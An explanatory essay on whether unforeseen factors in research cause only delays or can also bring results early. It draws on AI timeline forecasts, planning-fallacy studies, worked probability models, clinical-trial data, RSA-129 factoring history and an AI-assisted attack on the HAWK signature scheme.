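# Do unknown unknowns in research only cause delay, or can they also be shortcuts?

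## The question and the terms it uses

When researchers forecast the date of a result, they consider the steps they can see, the tools they have, and the difficulties they already know about. An *unknown unknown* is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the estimate because the forecaster has not thought of it. People who plan projects usually cite unknown unknowns as a reason to push dates back. This is less clearly right for research, where a method nobody foresaw can also solve a problem early.

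Both positions appear in a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong. The forum had published "AI Timelines", a written dialogue whose participants compared their forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. Part of the gap came from how much time each of them added for things going wrong. In the comments, a reader admitted to adding "fudge factors" to forecasts because of unknown unknowns. Kokotajlo replied that unknown unknowns should widen a forecast in both directions, because there are unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers. He called it "a huge mistake" that many people only ever move their dates later.

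The reader replied that, in their experience, the hidden factors in civil engineering and in bringing consumer products to market had mostly been blockers. In Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and in solar panels, they seemed to be split about evenly between blockers and accelerants, or even to favour accelerants. The reader asked what makes a field go one way or the other. Kokotajlo replied that the engineering cases were simply the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. In his view, that habit is a fact about how people forecast, not about the world.

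This may be premature, because the reader's two groups of cases differ in both field and forecasting method. People forecast a bridge by imagining the steps of building it, and they forecast solar panels by extending a trend. A trend line already reflects whatever obstacles and breakthroughs occurred while the data accumulated, and because it is fitted to that data, the surprises fall on both sides of it. The contrast could come from either difference or both, so it cannot show whether bridges meet more hidden obstacles than solar panels do.

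### Obstacles, shortcuts and the planning fallacy

The phrase "unknown unknowns" tends to suggest bad news because of how it has been used. It was common in American weapons procurement by the late 1960s. Lieutenant General William Bunker said in 1968 that complex weapons systems bring two kinds of technical problem, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns, and the industry shortened the second phrase to "unk-unks". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary who made the phrase famous in 2002, remarked that unknown unknowns tend to be the difficult ones. But a factor that nobody listed can also be helpful, so it is useful to have a separate word for each kind. An *obstacle* is an unknown unknown that makes a goal take longer than forecast, and a *shortcut* is one that makes it take less time.

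The *planning fallacy* is a different concept, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after long experience of similar projects running late. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the name in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They noted that the tendency often persists when underestimation carries a penalty, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole cause. They argued that planners take an internal approach, now usually called the *inside view*, in which they think about the parts of the case in front of them. A building, for example, finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if there are twenty independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

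Any builder could list strikes and bad weather as risks, so they are not unknown unknowns. The planning fallacy can therefore make forecasts too early even when there are no unknown unknowns, because people combine small known risks badly. The plan in this example also assumes that everything goes smoothly, so nearly every departure from it is a delay.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to take the *outside view*, which means treating the project as one of many and estimating its duration from how long such projects usually take. This accounts for unknown unknowns without anyone having to name them, because the durations of past projects already include the effects of whatever turned up, good or bad. The LessWrong essay *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends this approach, saying that the estimate will sound hideously long and ignore everything special about your project, but that you should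 believe it anyway.

That advice requires finished projects that resemble the new one. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record behind it, and many research goals are like that. They suggested a partial solution, which is to compare projects on a different quantity. Novel products differ widely in cost, but the percentage by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. Outsiders' forecasts can be biased too. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how long someone else's task will take, which fits Kokotajlo's point that the error belongs to the person forecasting.

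*Hofstadter's law* is a joking version of the same worry. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that "it always takes longer than you expect", even when you allow for the law itself. He had computer chess in mind. In the 1950s, people such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a machine champion within ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years off. Taken literally, the law makes forecasting impossible, because every correction requires another. In practice people correct once, and they disagree about how. In the dialogue, Erdil multiplied his forecasts by some factor, while Kokotajlo thought the right correction was more like "add three years". The choice hardly matters for a forecast of two years, but for a forecast of twenty, adding three gives 23 and doubling gives 40.

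Kokotajlo made the smaller correction because, he argued, Hofstadter's law applies when someone imagines a series of steps but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of a Moore's law graph to allow for the planning fallacy. He did double the time in his own shortest scenario. He could easily picture the event in 2025, and partly for that reason gave 2027 as his median.

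### Reading an arrival-time distribution

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The *arrival time* is the time from the forecast until somebody reaches the goal, treated as a random quantity. Its distribution describes how likely each waiting time is.

Suppose the arrival time T of a result follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of T follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Then T = m × e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, the median m is 10 years, and σ, which sets the spread, is 1. The essay *Task estimation* reports that completion times for software tasks fit a lognormal curve with σ = 1 and the developer's estimate as the median. This is only slight evidence about research problems that last for decades, but the distribution is convenient for showing what the terms mean.

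The *median* time to solve such a problem is 10 years, so half are solved within that time. The *10th percentile* is 2.8 years, so one problem in ten is solved within that time. The *90th percentile* is 36 years, so one in ten takes longer. The *mean*, or average, is 16.5 years, well above the median because a few very long delays raise it. About 69% of the problems are solved in less than the mean time.

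The *tail* of the distribution is the part that covers very long delays. A tail is *heavy* when the chance of very long delays falls off more slowly than exponentially, and *thin* when it falls off exponentially or faster. The lognormal has a heavy tail, while an exponential distribution with the same median of 10 years has a thin one. The two look similar for most problems, with 90th percentiles of 36 and 33 years, but the slowest 1% of problems take more than 102 years under the lognormal and more than 66 under the exponential. A forecaster with a few dozen past cases would have trouble telling which distribution they came from.

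The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that someone solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved. Under the exponential distribution it stays at about 7%, so a problem still unsolved after forty years has the same expected remaining wait as it had on the first day. Under the lognormal the hazard rate rises to a little over 8% around the sixth year, then falls to about 6% in year 20 and under 5% in year 40. A long period of failure therefore suggests a longer wait ahead. The median remaining wait is ten years at the start and twelve years after twenty years without success.

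### Bias, skew and direction

The claim that research "always takes longer" may mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

They may mean that forecasts have a *bias*, so that over many cases the dates people give are earlier than the median outcome. In the same lognormal example, if the forecaster announces five years when the true median is ten, about 76% of such forecasts will be too early. This bias comes only from the announced date, since the difficulty of the problems and the unlisted factors are unchanged. Announcing ten years would remove it.

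Or they may mean *skew*, which concerns the shape of the distribution. Delays can be very long, but no result can arrive before the forecast is made, so arrival times tend to spread further on the late side than on the early side. Forecasts can still be perfectly balanced. In the example, half the results arrive before the forecast of ten years and half after it, though one in ten takes more than 36 years. I suspect nobody would dispute that the late cases will be the famous ones, since people keep writing about a problem that overruns by decades and stop discussing one that is solved three years early.

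Skew does turn into bias when a project is a chain of steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a median of one year and the same spread as before. A planner who adds up the medians gets ten years, but the expected total is the sum of the means, which is 16.5 years. The project usually runs late, even though each step is as likely to finish early as late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write in *Time Predictions* (2018) that, in predicting time, two plus two is usually more than four. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a model of software tasks in which a few badly skewed tasks dominate the total.

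The remaining meaning is *direction*, or whether unlisted factors help or hurt on average. Settling this would require comparing the actual arrival time with the time the goal would have taken if only the listed factors had operated, and nobody observes the latter. Albert Hirschman's "Hiding Hand", the idea that unforeseen ingenuity offsets unforeseen difficulty, is a claim about direction. A record of late projects does not refute it, because bias or skew could produce the same record.

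Whether unknown unknowns cause delay "on average" can depend on how their effect is measured. Suppose the listed factors give exactly ten years, and an unlisted factor is equally likely to halve that time, leave it alone or double it. The possible arrival times are then 5, 10 and 20 years. The median stays at ten, but the mean rises to 11.7 because halving saves five years and doubling adds ten. The same possible outcomes therefore amount to a delay on average when measured in years, but cancel out when measured in proportional terms.

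A forecaster's listed factors might give a lognormal distribution of waiting times with a median of ten years and a fairly narrow spread, σ = 0.5. To account for unknown unknowns, one side of the 2023 exchange would double every waiting time, while Kokotajlo would widen the distribution, for example to σ = 1, and keep the median at ten years.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 20 years |
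|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed factors only | 5.3 years | 10 years | 11.3 years | 19 years | 8% | 8% |
| Every time doubled | 10.5 years | 20 years | 22.7 years | 38 years | 0.3% | 50% |
| Spread widened | 2.8 years | 10 years | 16.5 years | 36 years | 24% | 24% |

The doubled and widened forecasts have nearly the same 90th percentile, so they differ little on how long the delay might get. But doubling nearly rules out success within five years, while widening makes it three times as likely as in the original forecast. The widened forecast also has a later mean than the original, so Kokotajlo's advice is consistent with expecting more years of delay, but not with treating an early result as less likely because the forecaster is ignorant. Whether the median should stay the same is again the question of direction, which the arithmetic cannot answer.

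### Insight and scaling

Kokotajlo's exemption for trends applies only when there is a trend to extend, and not all progress follows one. *Scaling-driven progress* comes from steadily adding an input, such as computing power, data or production volume. *Insight-driven progress* depends on one or a few new ideas whose timing nobody controls.

Cotra said that, before looking at any evidence, one might have been evenly split between expecting AI systems to grow more interesting as computing power grew and expecting them to stay "super uninteresting" because they lacked deep insights that computing power does not provide. She thought the evidence by 2023 strongly favoured the first view. Erdil was less sure. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years on, he would judge a model built around computing power to have captured most of what mattered. If it had not, his forecast dates moved much later,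 because he saw no other clear path. He mentioned large advances in software as a possibility but found it much less compelling. He therefore expected that whatever the model might be missing would mostly cause delay.

The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues for the insight side with a comparison to bridges. Somebody has to know how to build a bridge that holds weight; it isn't enough that nothing prevents it. The essay also records Kokotajlo's counterpoint that things that grow do more or less succeed unless something blocks them. If a field resembles a growing organism, a forecaster can extrapolate its progress and watch for blockers, but if it resembles a bridge that nobody knows how to design, success could be far away even with no known blockers.

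Most real fields mix the two. Moore's law looks like pure scaling on a graph, but chipmakers needed a long series of inventions to keep it going. The models that Cotra and Kokotajlo used treat a better algorithm as a reduction in the computing power a task requires, so insights count as progress along a scaling curve. This works well enough when insights are small and frequent, but less well if the goal depends on one large idea. The mixture can change over time. Kokotajlo expected that once AI sped up research on algorithms tenfold, a field that had got half or more of its progress from added computing power would get most of it from better algorithms and from working through practical difficulties.

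## The case that hidden difficulties make research late

Someone could expect delay, as Erdil does, without thinking that people are bad at forecasting. Even if helpful and harmful surprises are equally common, a plan can run late by more than it can finish early.

A team that allows a month for a task can save at most a month, but the overrun has no such limit. An experiment that should take a month can take a year if a contaminated sample spoils the results and nobody notices for several months.

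Most research goals also need several tasks to succeed. A *route* is one complete way of reaching a goal, and every step of a route has to work, so doing very well at one step doesn't make up for failing at another. A team that synthesises a drug in a week instead of three months has made a good start, but if it then spends four years looking for a safe dose, the good start makes little difference. (A goal that several routes can reach is less fragile, since any one of them is enough.)

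When steps run side by side, the project has to wait for the slowest. Suppose five teams each build one part of an instrument, and each part is equally likely to take 8, 10 or 12 months. Each team takes ten months on average, but the instrument takes 11.7. It is ready in eight months only if all five teams finish in eight, which has a 1 in 243 chance. It takes twelve months if even one team does, which happens 87% of the time.

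Finally, a careful planner has already looked for the fastest route, so the plan includes every time saving the planner knows about. Most changes to such a well-tuned plan make it worse, so surprises are more likely to slow the project than to speed it up. Choosing the route that looks fastest also tends to underestimate the time needed. Suppose three routes would each really take ten months, and the planner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12 months. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the lowest of the three, which averages 8.7 months, so the project will run an average of 1.3 months late.

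This point about planners is weaker in research than in construction. An engineer who has built twenty bridges has probably seen most of the good ways to build one. Someone working on an open problem may know of only one or two approaches, and there could be much better ones they don't know about.

### A plan of ten steps

Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, done one after another and planned to take a month each. Each step has a 20% chance of meeting an unforeseen obstacle that adds five months. The chance of meeting no obstacles is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average two steps meet one, so the expected length is 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 months, twice the plan. About one such project in eight meets four or more obstacles and takes at least 30 months.

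If each step also has a separate 20% chance of a shortcut that saves its whole planned month, the expected length falls by two months but is still 18 months. The chance of finishing within ten months rises by less than one percentage point. Shortcuts like these would cancel the obstacles on average only if all ten steps turned out to be unnecessary.

These results depend on the assumptions, as the table shows.

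| Assumption | Chance of finishing within ten months | Expected length |
|---|---|---|
| Five-month obstacles, no shortcuts | 11% | 20 months |
| Five-month obstacles, and shortcuts that save the planned month | 12% | 18 months |
| The same, but a shortcut also avoids any obstacle in its step | 19% | 16 months |
| One-month obstacles, and shortcuts that save the planned month | 61% | 10 months |
| A 20% chance that one hidden cause delays all ten steps by five months each, no shortcuts | 80% | 20 months |

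Most of the delay comes from the size of the obstacles. If an obstacle adds only as much time as a shortcut saves, the two cancel and the project takes ten months on average. The five-month figure is an assumption. The general argument shows only that an obstacle can add more time than the step was expected to take, while a shortcut confined to that step can save at most the expected time. A discovery that replaced six steps at once could save much more, but a model that treats the steps one at a time cannot represent it.

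The 11% chance of finishing on plan is also correct only if the obstacles are independent. If all ten steps depend on the same theory, and that theory could be wrong, the project might finish on time in four cases out of five and take sixty months in the fifth. The average delay is the same, but a forecaster who had watched a few such projects might well conclude that plans are reliable.

Hidden difficulties may well be connected in this way. In *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* (2019), Browning, a professor of operations management, notes that they can come from unforeseen interactions among known parts of a project. Ten steps have 45 possible pairs, and a planner who thinks about the steps one at a time may not consider any of them. Browning also argues that many unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. After a disaster or an overrun,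 investigators commonly find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge. If so, planners could remove some of the hidden difficulty by asking around, and the ten-step project would run closer to plan. Browning says that uncertainties can also be opportunities, though nearly all the unknown unknowns in the essay are unwelcome.

### Forecasts compared with finished work

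The best-known evidence that people finish later than they expect is *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses for a best estimate of when they would submit, and for a worst-case date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days and the worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, but the students took 55.5 days on average. About 30% finished by their best-estimate date, and just under half finished by their worst-case date.

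The 55.5 days covers only the 33 students who finished, so the true average was even longer. The other four had not submitted when the records ended, two semesters after the survey. The errors were also lopsided, which fits the asymmetry argument. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate, some finished very late, and almost nobody finished much earlier than expected.

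It's less clear that unknown unknowns caused the delays. In another of their studies, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and 3% were about what might get in the way. Students know about illness, other deadlines and their own laziness, so the delays may have come more from neglecting familiar problems than from hidden ones.

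Data on software tasks are less one-sided, showing early finishes as well as late ones. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines about 10,000 estimates that 22 developers made at one company over ten years. Very roughly 30% of the estimates were too low. Tasks that developers expected to take one hour took a median of one hour but an average of 1.36 hours, because overruns added more time than early finishes saved.

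Larger tasks, however, took less time than estimated. Those with an estimate of 100 hours took 63 on average. Some of this gap is probably statistical, since any group of tasks selected for high estimates will include many overestimates. But Cullum, who ran the company, also described a change in how the developers worked. They sat beside their clients, who came straight to their desks when work was late, and they learned to expect problems and add a margin, generally of 5 to 20%. The larger tasks had more technical unknowns, so people who deliberately allow for hidden difficulties can allow too much. These figures count only hours of work, though, and a task that takes few hours can still finish late if it spends weeks waiting for something else.

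Schedules measured in calendar time look more like the students' theses. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that a researcher named Little found that the ratio of actual to estimated software schedules followed a lognormal distribution rather than a normal one, with a long tail of late projects.

Clinical trials are closer to research, and public registries keep their originally planned dates. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* covers trials in children under European Union rules. Among the 124 that had finished by November 2017, the median trial finished 0.2 years late. A quarter finished at least 0.3 years early, and a quarter at least 1.3 years late. Early finishes were fairly common, but the delays were longer. Another 202 trials had not finished, and some of those will have added to the long delays.

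The record is worse when it includes the trials that failed. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* (Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues, 2023) compared the original plans of 2,542 randomised trials in surgery with what happened. Only 20.4% finished within the planned time. About half finished late, with a median delay of 12.2 months, and a quarter of the late trials took more than twice as long as planned. Researchers abandoned 21.5%, and 8.5% were still running past their planned end. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found a similar pattern in the studies in children that the US drug regulator requires of manufacturers, who completed 24.3% of the 222 studies by their original due date.

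These figures are strong evidence that research projects run late, but weaker evidence about research that depends on a discovery. The registry doesn't require researchers to explain delays, but slow patient recruitment is a well-known reason surgical trials are abandoned, and anyone planning a trial could list it as a risk beforehand. Trials also have little room for shortcuts, because if patients need a year of follow-up, a new idea can't shorten that time.

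### Yudkowsky's rocket

In a 2023 podcast interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay *Planning Fallacy*, argued that surprises usually hurt when a design must hit a narrow target. He was discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something, and that being wrong about the first rocket you build is not surprising. He said it would be surprising if the error made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel you thought was required", and made it easier to steer than you had feared.

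Very few of the possible arrangements of a rocket's parts will fly. Engineers find one by relying on what they believe about fuel, heat and metal. If a belief is wrong, it changes the design in a way unrelated to flying well, and most such changes produce a rocket that doesn't work. This supports the claim that surprises hurt a plan someone has already tuned. It applies to whether a design works at all as well as to how long it takes, since a failure becomes a delay when engineers can rebuild and try again.

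In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) replied that the effect of a mistake depends on who made it. If the engineer who expects the rocket to fly has made a mistake, the odds of success go down. But Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who has given several reasons why the rocket will fail, and if one of those reasons is wrong, the odds should go up. This seems right to me. A forecast that rests mainly on a list of difficulties can be wrong because some of them aren't real, in which case things go better than forecast.

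Pope also disputed that the target is narrow. Arbitrarily doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank will destroy the rocket, but people who train neural networks can often double the size of the model or the amount of data, change nothing else, and get a better result. Yudkowsky had once been sceptical that a complicated alignment proposal would work on the first try. He said that in a world where it did, generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI systems to produce images, would have worked on the first try too. He assumed that they had needed a lot of adjustment, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day.

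One method that worked quickly is weak evidence about a whole field, and this one was for making AI systems capable, which may be easier than making them do what people want. The example still shows that fields differ in how precise a solution must be, and that a forecaster can misjudge this. Yudkowsky's argument is sound where small errors usually cause failure, but it doesn't show that a particular research problem is like that.

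Even rockets fail less often than their reputation suggests. After SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in March 2006, Dwayne Day counted the first orbital launches of different rocket families in The Space Review and found that most had not failed. Hill (2006) replied in *First flight success isn't the whole story* that the success rate was only a little above half, and that the list mixed completely new rockets with ones derived from earlier vehicles. An all-new rocket from a new company rarely reaches orbit on its first attempt. Neither count contradicts Yudkowsky, since a rocket that launches successfully has performed as planned, not twice as well. But Hill's distinction suggests that narrow targets are most dangerous to people who have no tested design to build on.

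### Missing early finishes and biased forecasters

One objection to the evidence is that records of finished work may hide shortcuts. If people use all the time they have, a task that could have finished early will finish on its deadline, and nobody will record that it went well. For example, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average, and students with two weeks finished after 9.1 days.

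Similarly, a developer at Cullum's company who finished a task half an hour early didn't automatically start the next one, and might talk to a user or return some calls instead. When a task ran over, people found the extra time by postponing other work or taking it home. Jones and Cullum still recorded many tasks that took less time than expected, but the time saved didn't necessarily let other work start sooner.

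Completion dates are therefore a poor guide to how often shortcuts occur, but the projects are still just as late. In the ten-step example, if each team that saves a month spends it on something else, the expected length goes back from 18 months to 20. The objection is also weaker for an open problem with no deadline, because whoever finds a quick solution has a strong reason to publish it.

Another reply, from Kokotajlo, is that overruns come from how people forecast, not from the world. The assignment with the one-hour task supports him. Before predicting when they would finish, some students had to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, then describe how the same thing could happen this time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days. Students without this instruction predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The exercise removed the bias without changing how hard the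 task was, and the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

Connecting past work to the new task did not make individual predictions more accurate, however. The typical error was just under two days in both groups, but in the group that did this, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. Recalling past assignments without applying them to the new one did not remove the bias.

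People often, but not always, underestimate how long tasks will take. *Backward planning*, a later psychology paper, lists studies that found underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks. A 2012 review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, as summarised by Silicon Canals, found that underestimates outnumbered overestimates in engineering and management studies but not in the psychology literature as a whole.

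*Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012), a conference paper for the Project Management Institute, reports contrasting results from two datasets, which together cover 4,000 public and private projects in the United States and Britain. In one dataset, practically every project went over budget. The other showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, and its small time overruns varied little with project size. The researchers concluded that the planning fallacy may not be universal, and that cognitive bias cannot be its only cause.

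They found that the way clients chose contractors affected performance, which suggests that incentives matter. A contractor bidding for work has a reason to promise an early date whether or not anyone believes it. Correcting budgets can also create an incentive to bid too low. If a client adds 25% to every budget, as in the method Bent Flyvbjerg derived from past projects, a contractor can bid 20% too low and expect the client to make up the difference.

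The second dataset is good evidence against the claim that projects always run late. It doesn't show that those projects met as many shortcuts as obstacles, because planners who expect obstacles can allow for them and still finish on time. The asymmetry argument is about plans that make no such allowance, so a forecaster who has already added time for hidden difficulties, as Erdil did, cannot use it to add that time again.

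## The case that surprises can shorten research too

The ten-step project runs late because every step has to work. But people who forecast research usually care about the goal, and the plan is only one way to reach it. If a chemist plans to synthesise a molecule in ten steps and a biologist then finds the same molecule in a sea sponge, the molecule is available even though the chemist's plan is no further along.

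Steps within a route add up, so an unlisted step makes the route longer. But when several routes lead to the same goal, the fastest one determines when the goal is reached. An unlisted route therefore brings the goal forward if it is faster than the planned one and makes no difference if it is slower. It can delay the goal only by taking people or money away from the planned route. The argument that most changes to a well-tuned plan make it worse doesn't apply here, because another route can succeed without anyone changing the plan.

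### Five routes that nobody listed

Suppose the planned route will take exactly 20 years, and there are five other routes that the forecaster hasn't thought of. These routes are independent, and each has a hazard rate of 2% a year. Alone, each would take 50 years on average and has only a 33% chance of succeeding within 20.

The hazard rates of independent routes add, so together the five have a rate of 10% a year. The chance that none of them has arrived after t years is e^(−0.1t). The chance that at least one arrives before the planned route is therefore 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. To get the expected arrival time, add up the chance that the goal is still unreached over the whole 20 years:

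∫₀²⁰ e^(−0.1t) dt = 10 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 8.6 years

A forecaster who knew only about the planned route would say 20 years, and would be more than 11 years too late on average.

Hidden obstacles can still delay the plan. If they double the planned route to 40 years, the expected arrival time rises only to 9.8 years, because one of the other routes nearly always gets there first. Someone who tracked plans rather than goals would record a project heading for a 20-year overrun, even though researchers would usually have reached the goal early.

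All of this depends on numbers that nobody could know in advance. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumption | Chance that an unlisted route arrives first | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Five routes at 2% a year each | 86% | 8.6 years |
| The same, but the planned route takes 40 years | 98% | 9.8 years |
| Only one of the five routes gets any funding | 33% | 16.5 years |
| Nobody starts on the five routes until year 10 | 63% | 16.3 years |
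| A 50% chance that one obstacle blocks all five routes | 43% | 14.3 years |
| The same, but the obstacle also makes the planned route take 40 years | 43% | 24.3 years |
| Five routes at 0.2% a year each | 18% | 18.1 years |
| Five routes at 0.2% a year each, and the planned route takes 40 years | 33% | 33.0 years |

The hazard rates matter most. If they are ten times lower, the unlisted routes save less than two years, too little to make up for a planned route that takes twice as long as expected. Researchers can't estimate the hazard rate of a route they haven't thought of, but they can look at how often similar problems were solved by a method nobody had planned to use.

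A shared obstacle can reverse the result. If all six routes need the same missing piece of theory, the alternatives are likely to fail exactly when the plan is in trouble. The expected arrival is then later than the original forecast, even with a 43% chance of an early success.

Funding matters because a route has a nonzero hazard rate only if somebody is working on something that could lead to it. That person needn't be working on the goal itself, so an unfunded route can sometimes still succeed. But if everyone believes in the plan and works on nothing else, the 20-year forecast may come true partly because people believed it.

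### How people judge chains and alternatives

People also seem to misjudge alternatives that they do know about. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described a study by Bar-Hillel in which people chose which of two events to bet on. There were three kinds of event:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red (a 50% chance)
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time (48%)
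- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%)

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely event both times.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. People therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events will occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one will. The overestimate makes them too optimistic about plans such as developing a new product, which require a series of things to go right.

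Their examples of underestimation were about failure. A nuclear reactor can malfunction if any one of its essential components fails, so people tend to think it safer than it is. Similarly, a research goal with several routes can be reached if any one of them works. In the five-route example, someone who starts from each route's 33% chance and adjusts upward too little will guess well below 86%.

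The marble bets differed by only a few percentage points, so they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. The two errors also push a forecast in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger in research. Leaving a route off the list is a more basic problem than adjusting a probability badly, because even a forecaster who handled probabilities perfectly would give the missing route no weight.

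### Codebreaking and RSA-129

Codebreaking is the clearest real example. Cryptographers judge a cipher by how much work the most efficient known attack requires. For a given cipher and key length, new discoveries can only reduce that amount, unless a published attack turns out to be wrong. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) responded to surprises of this kind, which it called "better-than-expected" attacks on popular hash functions (functions that reduce a file to a short fingerprint).

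Codebreaking is also useful because designers often publish an estimate of how hard their system is to break. The encryption system RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, or finding the primes that multiply to give it. In August 1977, its inventors offered $100 in Martin Gardner's magazine column to the first person to decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years, even on an imaginary computer far faster than any real one.

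It took 17 years to find the factors, which Atkins, Graff and colleagues did on 2 April 1994. They describe the work in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the decoded message. About 600 people contributed time on more than 1,600 computers over the internet, and the main part of the calculation took just under 220 days.

Better factoring methods explain most of the error. Computers had improved a great deal since 1977, but Rivest's imaginary machine was still out of reach in 1994. Atkins and colleagues calculated that the same machine would need two months with a newer method. This is 240 quadrillion times faster than the 1977 estimate, an improvement they attributed "solely to improved factoring methods". They suspected that Rivest had miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years, which would still leave a factor of 24 quadrillion.

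*A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) describes the origins of the methods. In 1970, the limit for factoring was about 20 digits for a hard number. By 1980, the continued fraction method had made factoring 50-digit numbers commonplace. Pomerance thought of the quadratic sieve in 1981, and it had factored a 116-digit number by 1990 and RSA-129 by 1994. Hendrik Lenstra had discovered the elliptic curve method in 1985, and John Pollard had proposed the number field sieve in 1988, inspired by work on a different problem. In 1996, the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have needed. So if nobody had invented the quadratic sieve, someone might still have decoded the RSA-129 message only a few years later.

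These routes were not independent, however. The continued fraction method and both sieves build on an idea that Maurice Kraitchik had in the 1920s, and if it had failed on large numbers, all three would have failed. One of the shortcuts, the continued fraction method, wasn't new. It had its first major success around 1970, so other specialists already had a faster method than the one Rivest probably had in mind. Atkins and colleagues suggest that he used the fastest method with a published running-time analysis.

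The quadratic sieve also shows that progress on a route can be slow when few people work on it. Pomerance had trouble persuading anyone to try it because many of the people who factored large numbers were satisfied with the continued fraction method. The first person to use it on a big number was Joseph Gerver, who was learning to program. In late 1982 Pomerance convinced researchers at Sandia Laboratories to run it on a Cray supercomputer, and they soon began setting records. Another Sandia team had just designed a security chip that relied on nobody being able to factor numbers of about 100 digits, and the laboratory had to scrap the chip.

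Rivest's 40 quadrillion years was an estimate of how long one particular method would take, not a forecast of when the message would be read. Apart from a possible slip in the arithmetic, it may have been correct for that method, though a faster one already existed. The inventors' larger mistake was to infer from it that the message would "never be recovered". A better example of a forecast is from 1976, when the mathematician Richard Guy said he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of about 80 digits before the end of the century. People were factoring much larger ones by 1990. After their own success, Atkins and colleagues thought it better not to make any firm prediction about the 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) that RSA commonly used at the time.

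Decoding one message did not end RSA either, because its users moved to longer keys. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored a 260-digit RSA number, ten digits longer than the record set in 2020. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that the keys now in use are more than twice that length. Factoring one of those is a separate goal, which researchers had not reached after almost fifty years of improving their methods.

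### HAWK

HAWK is a more recent case, in which the surprise came from an AI system. It is a digital signature scheme, which proves that a message came from a particular sender. Its designers published it in 2022 and intended it to stay secure even against quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, advanced it and eight other schemes to the third round of a selection process (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review.

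Eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with some guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they withdrew the scheme the next day.

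HAWK would probably not have lasted much longer even if Anthropic had never tried to attack it, because other people were close to the same result. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". A human researcher reached similar results later that week. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used the AI model GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach.

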